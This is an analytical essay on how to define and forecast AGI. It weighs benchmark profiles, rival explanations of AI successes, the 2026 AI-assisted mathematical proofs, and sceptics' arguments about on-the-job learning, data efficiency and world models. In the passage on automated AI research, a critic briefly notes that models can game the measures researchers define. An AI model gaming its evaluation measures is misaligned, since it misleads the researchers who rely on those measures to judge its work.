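Even with a perfect measure of real work, a forecaster would have to decide how much success is enough. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's usual 50% success threshold is arbitrary and low, because the main weakness of current AI is unreliability. He is clearly right about some jobs, such as accounting, where getting half of the accounts wrong would be unacceptable. But Lewis notes that for a goal such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could transform the world. The level that matters depends on how serious a failure is and how easily someone can detect it, so no single percentage is right for all cognitive work.

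Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score for AGI itself in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide general intelligence into ten abilities, based on a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. Each is worth 10 points, so a system that matched such an adult in all ten would score 100%.

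| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is weak evidence of when a model will score 100%. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line would reach 100% in early 2029. But the line assumes that progress in some abilities predicts progress in others. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so further progress in those could not raise the total. Its score for storing long-term memories was zero, the same as GPT-4's. To gain the remaining 43 points, developers must solve problems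 such as this one, which are different from those they solved between 2023 and 2025.

Adding up the points also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI by total score, but 20% by the number of abilities that had reached the human level (two out of ten). If a general system can be only as good as its weakest ability, GPT-5 was at zero, the same as GPT-4. No experiment can show which of these three measures is correct, because they reflect different ideas of what "general" means.

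This unevenness is known as jaggedness. A model can be very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford University, as described by R&D World, has examples from models that are now several generations old. One version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. Models beat experts on difficult multiple-choice science questions, 93% to 81%, but on a test of working with scientific papers, the best system scored 39% and people with doctorates scored 84%. New models may well have closed some of these gaps, but that doesn't change what the examples show about thresholds, since a developer can fix one weakness without changing the others.

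*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. An evaluator would test a system on each faculty, using private tasks that it can't have seen, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty, rather than a single total.

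Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is below the human median in even one faculty to struggle with some real-world work. They describe two higher standards: beating the median in all ten faculties, and reaching the 99th percentile in all ten. Either could serve as a definition of AGI, and both are more demanding than they sound. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten (1/2^10). The faculties are correlated, so more people would qualify, but still a minority. A system could therefore miss the lower standard for AGI while having a better profile than nearly everyone in the sample.

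The framework can't yet produce a date because many of the tests it needs don't exist, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests in other areas are public, so their questions may end up in training data. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Better tools could then move a system past the threshold without any change in the model.

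If a standard for AGI requires every cognitive faculty, AI will meet it only when its weakest faculty is good enough. METR's time horizon and most of the tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index mainly measure programming, mathematics and similar work, where AI is strongest. To predict when AI will meet such a standard, a forecaster needs a trend for learning from experience or for social judgement, but nobody has measured either for long enough to establish one.

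## General intelligence as the best explanation of what AI can do

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the best-known early version of the observer's argument. They gave GPT-4 unfamiliar tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and concluded from the range of its abilities that it was an early but incomplete form of AGI. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, credits them with making this claim explicit for language models. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues went further in *Nature*, arguing in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AGI is already here.

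### The argument that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think it's clear that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. They also say we should judge AI by what it does, as we judge other people, since we don't examine people's brains to check whether they understand.

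Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California describes the evidence from Chen and colleagues as three tiers of increasing difficulty. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than we require of a person.

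This standard is far lower than the one for top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), so someone could agree that AGI in this sense arrived by February 2026 and still expect TED-AI to take decades.

Much of the article answers objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of the answers:

| Objection to calling language models intelligent | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
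|---|---|
| They have no model of the world | A world model is only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed |
| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent |
| They have no body | People would call an alien that communicated by radio intelligent |
| They make things up | People have false memories and assert them confidently |
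| They need far more examples than children do | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one year |

Philosophers who commented on Daily Nous found some of these answers too quick. Daniel Story objected that the definition of general intelligence seems to shift. If it means doing almost everything human minds do, including controlling a body, then the alien may be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Will Conner thought a general system might have to form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them adaptively. The oracle example assumes without argument that this is unnecessary.

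The chess answer has a similar weakness. How slowly someone learned chess doesn't matter once they have mastered it, but learning a new job from a few examples is itself a cognitive task that people do all the time, so a system that can't do it fails part of the definition.

### Does the same behaviour justify the same conclusion?

Tim Maudlin, another of the philosophers, rejected the definition itself. He argued that a big enough look-up table, listing a good reply to every possible conversation, would behave exactly like an intelligent person without being intelligent. He also denied that it is biased to ask more of machines than of people, because an inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know, including how the system came about. A shopper can tell at a glance that something in a grocery store is fruit, but should look harder after learning that many people have been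 making convincing fakes.

Passing an exam can be weaker evidence of understanding for a language model than for a student. Suppose that a student or model that understands a subject has a 90% chance of passing an exam in it. A student who doesn't understand it has a 1% chance, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 90. A language model may have trained on thousands of similar questions, so its chance of passing without understanding might be 30%, which gives a ratio of only 3. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability of understanding to 99% for the student and 75% for the model.

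In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give an example of different processes producing similar outputs. When language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdict using different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

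Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, formalises a stricter rule that some scientists recommend, under which behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if the system also has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. This seems too strict for the exam, because a ratio of 3 is still evidence, though weak, and a better exam would raise the ratio.

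The look-up table works as an objection to a definition, but it can't explain how real models work because it would be far too large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin grants that the table is impossibly large, but replies that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can be much smaller, and gives language models as the example. This reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

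### Four rival explanations

The other serious explanations are less extreme than the look-up table, and each predicts failures that we would not expect from a system with general ability.

| Explanation of an AI system's successes | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Recall of training data | Success drops when someone changes the names, numbers or wording of a known problem |
| Many narrow heuristics | The system handles new numbers, but irrelevant details or unfamiliar combinations of rules mislead it |
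| Human guidance | Success drops when people stop choosing the approach, correcting mistakes and picking out the good results |
| Search with automatic checking | Success depends on the number of attempts and is confined to work that a program can check |

These can all be partly true, and a system with some general ability might also use every one of them.

Critics often propose a broader explanation, that language models only predict likely text. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that models generate text from learned associations, and that this text looks like reasoning because the training data contains so much human reasoning. They also argue that asking a model to think step by step improves its answers because step-by-step text tends to appear with correct solutions in that data.

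The view that models rely on learned associations is largely right as a description of how they train and produce text. But it applies equally to the problems a model solves and the ones it fails, so it can't explain the difference. Semmelweis rejected explanations of childbed fever for the same reason. Explaining the difference requires identifying which associations the model has learned. If they include a procedure that works on any problem of a given kind, this view is no longer an alternative to the view that the model reasons.

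### Altered and unfamiliar problems

The simplest way to test whether a model is recalling an answer is to change the problem. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 reasoning problems, most newly written and the rest altered to be harder to recognise. GPT-4 solved none of them, and its explanations contained basic logical errors. Arkoudas concluded that GPT-4 could not reason and that something else, such as memorisation, probably explained its better performances. Arkoudas limited this conclusion to GPT-4, since later systems would need new tests.

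Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a larger test, GSM-Symbolic, in 2024. They took 100 school mathematics problems from a popular benchmark and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, as we would expect if they were recalling answers. In a second test, they added a sentence that seemed relevant but wasn't, such as one saying that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. Accuracy then fell by up to 65%. This fits narrow heuristics better than recall, because a model that has learned to subtract whatever number comes next will subtract the small fruit.

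*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated GSM-Symbolic on 20 models with thousands of variations, and warned against firm claims that models do or do not show "genuine reasoning". Small drops can occur by chance, since a model that can solve 90% of such problems will typically score about three points above or below that on a set of 100. A fall of two or three points after the numbers in the problems are changed is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, although a fall of 65% is far too large to be due to chance.

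The computer scientist François Chollet designed a test to address this problem in 2019. He argued that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task with enough training data, so a test of intelligence should measure how well a system handles tasks it has not prepared for. In the resulting benchmark, ARC-AGI, each puzzle has its own rule. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after the rule has changed them, then must apply the rule to a new grid. Some of the puzzles are private, so models can't have memorised their answers.

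In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of a private set of puzzles, and 88% when it used about 170 times as much computing power. These scores were hard to explain by recall. But o3 had trained on most of the public practice puzzles, and it solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles in a harder second version released in March 2025, although people could solve them. At that point, heuristics for the first kind of puzzle, combined with a lot of search, seemed like a good explanation of o3's results. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved 85% of the second version.

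This rise weakens the claim that models lack something the puzzles require, but it doesn't show how they improved. Developers knew the format by then and could generate practice puzzles of the same kind. For Chollet's purpose, the most informative result is a model's first score on a new format, before anyone has trained for it, and o3's first score was very low.

### Evidence from inside the models

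Researchers can also look for the rival mechanisms directly. One well-studied example is the induction head, a small circuit Anthropic described in 2022 that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "A" preceded "B" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "B" when "A" appears again. This works even on random sequences that appear nowhere in the training data, so the circuit is following a procedure rather than recalling memorized text. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues that, given such circuits, it is very strained to explain everything models do as filling in gaps between training examples.

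Later experiments changed a model's internal state and observed the effects. When a model works out how many legs an animal has, it can represent "spider" internally before it answers, without writing the word. When researchers replaced the internal representation of "France" with that of "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match, which would not happen if each answer were memorised separately. Suppressing these shared representations damaged complex reasoning, such as decoding a cipher, but left ordinary text prediction largely intact. So at least some models seem to contain both flexible reasoning and shallower habits, and a correct answer could come from either.

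Other experiments support the view that models rely on heuristics. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the turn-by-turn directions of New York taxi rides. It chose legal turns almost every time, as if it had learned the street map. But when they reconstructed the map implied by its choices, it included streets that don't exist. When they closed 1% of the real streets, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. This was a small model trained for one task, so the result is weak evidence about how good the maps inside today's large models are. But it shows that a system can perform almost perfectly under normal conditions even with a poor model of the world.

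Language models have become more coherent as they have become more capable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single underlying set of beliefs could predict a model's different outputs. It predicted them poorly for early language models and well for highly capable ones, although a sceptic could accept this result and still deny that models have beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small changes can still cause models to go wrong, and that what they write is sometimes inconsistent with what they do as agents.

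### The mathematics of 2026

Open mathematical problems are a strong test of the recall hypothesis because there is no known answer to remember. Four results stand out:

| Problem | Question | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (1946) | How many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart? | In May an OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than Paul Erdős had conjectured |
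| Jacobian conjecture | Must a certain kind of polynomial map have a polynomial inverse? | In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable showed that it need not, in three or more dimensions |
| Navier–Stokes problem | Can the equations of fluid flow produce infinite speeds from a smooth start? | Yes, with a smooth outside force (OpenAI, September) and without one (Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge with AI, November) |
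| Riemann hypothesis (1859) | Do all the important zeros of the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread, lie on one line? | In November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved that they do |

There were also many less famous results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

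**Recall.** At the start of the year, recall was still a reasonable explanation of AI's results. A paper on AI solutions to Erdős problems, quoted in Leiter Reports, warned that other researchers had traced four supposedly new solutions to existing literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered another of the problems. Recall of whole answers can't explain the four results in the table, which experts had sought for decades.

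Recall of techniques is harder to rule out. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that, unlike other recent AI proofs, OpenAI's October proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis has been unpacked by experts. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says this proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with but had not managed to put together. His first impression is that the proof of the full hypothesis has "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of the full proof is new theory.

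Most human mathematics also combines known techniques, so finding them in an AI proof would not show that the system lacks general ability. It would be relevant to the narrower question of whether AI can invent the kind of concept that starts a new field.

**Human guidance.** Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was reading unconscious cues from its questioners. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this by using questioners who didn't know the answer. Similarly, nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge could not have leaked the proof to Claude. But someone guiding an AI can suggest a good approach without knowing where it will lead.

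According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge admits to not yet fully understanding. The amount of human help with Navier–Stokes is disputed. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working from a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

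People did much less when Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic says that staff commented occasionally on priorities over eleven days, but wrote no mathematics and no code beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had found the proof in the 1990s, so this is evidence that AI can carry out a huge project with little help, but not that it can choose a promising approach to an unsolved problem. Human guidance therefore still partly explains the Riemann proof, mainly its direction.

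**Search** is the rival explanation with the most support. In 2025 mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes and scores many candidate solutions, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes another system, which solved nine open Erdős problems by having a language model propose steps and Lean check them.

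The same method produced harder results. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had drawn on decades of human research to raise the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. All 650 ideas from its first round of work failed. Live Science reported that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, equivalent to running one agent for about a century.

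But the search was guided. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in July that the Jacobian counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. A blind search would have 10^50 possible sequences to try. A model that picks the right move 80% of the time would complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, and a large company can afford that many attempts.

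This works only with a checker that can find the one good attempt among 70,000. In business strategy or historical research, a model with the same 80% accuracy in judging steps would produce just as many bad attempts for each good one, and nobody could easily tell which was good. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that models can judge which steps are promising, but much weaker evidence that they can work reliably without a checker.

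**Narrow heuristics.** All these results are in mathematics, so they can't show whether the ability extends outside it. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But the results span geometry, fluid flow and prime numbers, so a few tricks for one kind of problem are unlikely to explain them.

A system with enough heuristics would also be hard to distinguish from a generally intelligent one. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human intelligence consists mostly of brittle expertise in particular domains. If so, a system made of millions of specialised modules should count as generally intelligent too. This seems right if general intelligence is defined only by which tasks a system can do. But whether a system has many modules or a single general ability matters for forecasting, because developers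 might have to add each new module separately, whereas a general ability would carry over to new work.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, which 17 million lines of Lean code don't. Whether or not they are right about the word "proof", the code establishes that the hypothesis is true, and two independent groups have confirmed it. But their complaint does point to Claude's weakness at another cognitive task, explaining a result clearly. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge judged it too unreadable to publish.

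### A general factor in test scores

Another argument for general ability starts from the pattern of scores across many tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, *g* or general intelligence, explains this. Krakauer looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers.

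Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, one such combination accounted for 90% of the variation. In human tests the figure is usually 40–60%. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, with 591 models, found about 66%.

Krakauer separates two meanings of a general factor. One is a statistical summary of scores that rise and fall together, and the other is a real ability that causes them to do so. Only the second would support the observer's argument, and a high percentage doesn't establish it. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

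share = r + (1 − r)/K

Suppose that larger training runs raise scores on tests of five unrelated skills, and that this general progress causes nine times as much variance in each score as everything else combined. The correlation between any two tests is then 0.9, and the first principal component explains 0.9 + 0.1/5, or 92%, of the total variance. This is close to Krakauer's 90%, even though being good at one skill in this example doesn't help with another. Krakauer lists this alternative to general intelligence, along with overlapping training data and developers who aim at known benchmarks.

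Comparing models from the same period should reduce the effect of general progress. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share peaked at 92% for eight models from 2023 and early 2024. It fell to 64% for models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This could mean that AI became more specialised, but the last group has only four models. With so few, the share would average about 60% even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer also says the sample is too small to confirm the change.

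Scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). This suggests that no single strong ability drove all the scores, since such an ability should have made these two rise and fall together. However, near-maximum scores on HumanEval could have hidden the connection.

### From some generality to AGI soon

On this evidence, recall alone can't explain what the best models do, and it is fair to call them "general to some degree". To conclude that AGI is near, the observer also has to choose a definition of AGI and identify what current systems lack by that definition. They may already meet the definition in *Nature*. Under a stricter one, the observer needs a reason to think that developers will soon supply the missing abilities. Fast progress in mathematics is such a reason only if whatever caused it will also produce those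 abilities.

AI that is good at mathematics could help AI researchers find ways to supply what models still lack. Understanding AI points out that the Riemann proof resembles some of the mathematical work that makes models more capable. Whether this leads to general intelligence depends partly on how much AI speeds up research and how quickly returns diminish. The AI Futures Project's forecasts rely on estimates of both, which remain very uncertain.

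The other possibility is direct transfer, in which training on mathematics makes a model better at unrelated work. Developers could test this by giving two copies of a model the same amount of extra training, one on mathematics and the other on ordinary text, and comparing them on tasks such as managing a project or teaching a beginner. If the copy trained on mathematics did much better, the 2026 proofs would be evidence about when AI will be able to do those other tasks. If it did no better, a forecaster would need a separate trend for each ability.

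## Arguments from what AI still cannot do

Written out in full, the sceptics' argument from the tasks that AI fails has six steps:

1. AI systems fail at a certain kind of task.
2. The best explanation is that they lack some ingredient of intelligence.
3. AGI requires that ingredient.
4. Developers won't obtain it by doing more of what they already do.
5. Finding another way will take a long time.
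6. So AGI is not near.

Any of the first five steps can be false while the others are true. The next model may succeed at the task, or the failure may come from poor software around the model. A system may manage without the ingredient, or more training may supply it. Or somebody may find a new method next year. Sceptics usually focus mostly on steps 2 and 4, although the date of AGI depends most directly on step 5.

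### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the best-known versions of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025). Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with the podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. The models didn't improve with practice. A model could pick up Patel's taste after seeing a few rewritten paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended. Patel thought written notes were a poor substitute for learning through practice, because nobody could learn the saxophone by reading about the previous student's mistakes.

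Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the difference is one of degree. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing whether something went well or badly and adjusting, much as a model does in reinforcement learning. AI systems were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but they were improving at both. If Greenblatt is right, step 4 of the argument fails.

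Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, defended step 4 by pointing out that AI companies were paying to train skills such as using Excel or a web browser into their models one at a time, which would make little sense if a model that learns like a person were close. This is some evidence of what the companies expected. But a company that expected such a model in three years might still want an Excel agent to sell in the meantime.

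Many agents now keep notes between sessions. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes "dreaming", in which Claude organises its memory and corrects mistakes. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.84 with memory and 0.66 without it on a test of database questions. When Claude worked with about 350,000 company documents, extending dreaming from 2 sessions to 128 raised the share of satisfactory answers from 13% to 48%.

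These scores don't separate remembering familiar material from getting better at new tasks. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured the two separately. Each system worked through 200 grid puzzles of 25 types, with each type appearing eight times on new grids. Each wrong answer or request for a demonstration used up part of the system's budget. Lenton and colleagues then stopped the learning, tested the system on familiar and unfamiliar types, and compared how much of the budget it used with how much the same system used when its memory was wiped before every puzzle.

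| What the system kept | Saving on familiar types | Saving on new types |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 12% | 0% |
| Notes written with expert guidance (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 74% | 7% |
| Changes to its weights, the numbers inside the model (Qwen3.5-9B) | 57% | 29% |

Of the savings on new types, only the 29% is clearly above zero. It came from training Qwen to imitate GLM, a stronger model, and attempts to train Qwen without a teacher failed. Both models are small, and better models may take better notes. IT之家 reports that in the game *Pokémon Red*, Claude Fable 5 kept 10 files of notes and won four badges, while the much older Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files and won one. Still, the puzzle results support Patel's doubt that notes can replace practice.

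Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. But he has kept his diagnosis. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but still can't be his video editor.

Patel gave up step 5. He now thinks AI will soon match the best human AI researchers, because a program can check many of the results of AI research, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. Automated researchers would then make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work lies in defining measures that models can't game. Patel replies that methods designed for one measure have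 often turned out to work more generally. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and first developed reasoning training on school mathematics and simple programming.

However, learning on the job may be unusually slow to measure. Each test of how well an AI editor knows a channel after six months takes six months to run, unless researchers find a faster substitute.

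### Learning from few examples

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in turning experience into skill. On this definition, a system lacks intelligence if it needs millions of examples to learn what a person learns from ten, however well it performs afterwards. In 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, connects this remark with the industry's focus on language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

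Chollet's latest puzzles require agents to adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on them in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so models can adapt to some new situations after training. But training still takes far more data than a person's education. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which at the upper end is nearly a million times as much.

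Patel argues that knowledge inherited through evolution does not explain the difference, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a large model's weights. Sight and hearing do not seem to explain it either, since people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

Larger models learn more from each token, but the 2022 scaling law implies a limit to this. When a developer divides computation between model size and data in the best way, the law's model-size term, A/N^α, is β/α, or 0.82, times its data term, B/D^β. An infinitely large model would remove the model-size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its size with no change in the loss. The saving in data would be:

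1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times

This is close to Patel's figure of about ten, and it leaves most of a million-fold gap unclosed. Step 4 is therefore well supported if "more of the same" means larger models, but other changes may help more. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the researcher Abram Demski points to the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train models on about as much language as a person learns from. They matched GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, by adjusting the models' design and repeating the data.

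Whether AGI must learn as efficiently as humans (step 3) depends on how AGI is defined. A company can train a skill into a model once, at enormous cost, and then use it in billions of sessions. That could be enough for AGI defined by "most economically valuable work" if most such work is predictable. It wouldn't be enough for top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which must also match the best experts at learning new skills.

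*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) takes the efficiency argument furthest, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that needed 60,000 years of simulated practice to reach the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. That is more than 2,500 times as much practice as a professional would have had after playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which adds up to about 23 years. Companies can't compensate with more training data in every field, because skills like psychotherapy and private negotiation leave few records to train on.

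One of the essay's five reasons why scaling would fail was that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The shortage of records is still a good argument, but a forecast of one in a thousand leaves almost no room for this kind of mistake.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. On this view, a language model can describe a falling cup but can't plan reliably, because it has no good model of what its actions would cause. LeCun proposes training systems on video and other sensory data to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the motion of every leaf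 on a tree. *Beyond scaling* (2026) puts LeCun's bet against today's language models at $1.03 billion.

LeCun has also argued that producing text one token at a time makes errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of sending an answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model never recovers from one, but reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026) notes that Claude cut its computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and even the short version is far longer than the formula seems to allow. The proof shows that errors in single tokens don't limit the length of what models can produce. It doesn't show that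 models can work this accurately alone, because a program checked the steps.

The claim about physical knowledge has held up better. Patel pointed out in June 2026 that a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations had not enabled AI to do complex, open-ended physical tasks. This failure is weak evidence for LeCun's diagnosis, because slow learning would explain it just as well as a missing world model does. A lack of physical skill would delay the full automation of labour more than it would delay TED-AI, which covers only cognitive work.

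### Ingredients nobody has named

Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long and rich search, and that people have so far discovered only a few of them. His case doesn't rest on any one ability. He says children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and then attach the word to it, while language models don't learn this way. Many people expect AI to go on to truly novel tasks because it does more kinds of task every year, and Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies that induction.

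Someone at a live debate between the two made a related point to Demski. Whenever a critic names a shortcoming, an optimist can suggest a remedy, but after enough rounds of this the optimist should expect there to be shortcomings that nobody has named. This applies van Fraassen's worry about a bad lot to a list of obstacles, since solving every problem on the list leads to AGI only if the list is complete.

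Demski, who put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at around 50%, replied that researchers don't need to foresee every obstacle because they can keep trying after each failure. Demski also argued that AI can speed up AI research without having every human ability, and can then help to find the abilities it lacks.

Demski conceded in 2025 that when he asked models to prove a new theorem, they produced plausible arguments containing a basic logical error, which newer models only made harder to find. Mathematical results from 2026 show that models can now prove new theorems, but they don't settle whether models can form new concepts. Toby Ord, quoted by Patel, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks AI research needs it even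 less than mathematics does, because AI companies mainly care whether a method works.

Benson-Tilsen's position is hard to test as a forecast, because there is no way to count the ideas that nobody has had yet. His argument therefore supports wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive better than it supports a late date.

### Is learning from human data intractable?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, give a deductive argument instead. They imagine an engineer who can draw perfect samples of human behaviour for free and use any learning method. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a given length, that responds to situations as a person might. The standard is low:

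P(response is human-like) ≥ P(human-like by chance) + ε

Here ε is a margin that may be small but must not shrink too fast as the situations become more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the problem is intractable by linking it to one already known to be hard, which is distinguishing data that a short program reproduces perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. An efficient solution to the engineer's problem would give fast randomised solutions to every problem in the class NP, which almost all experts believe is impossible.

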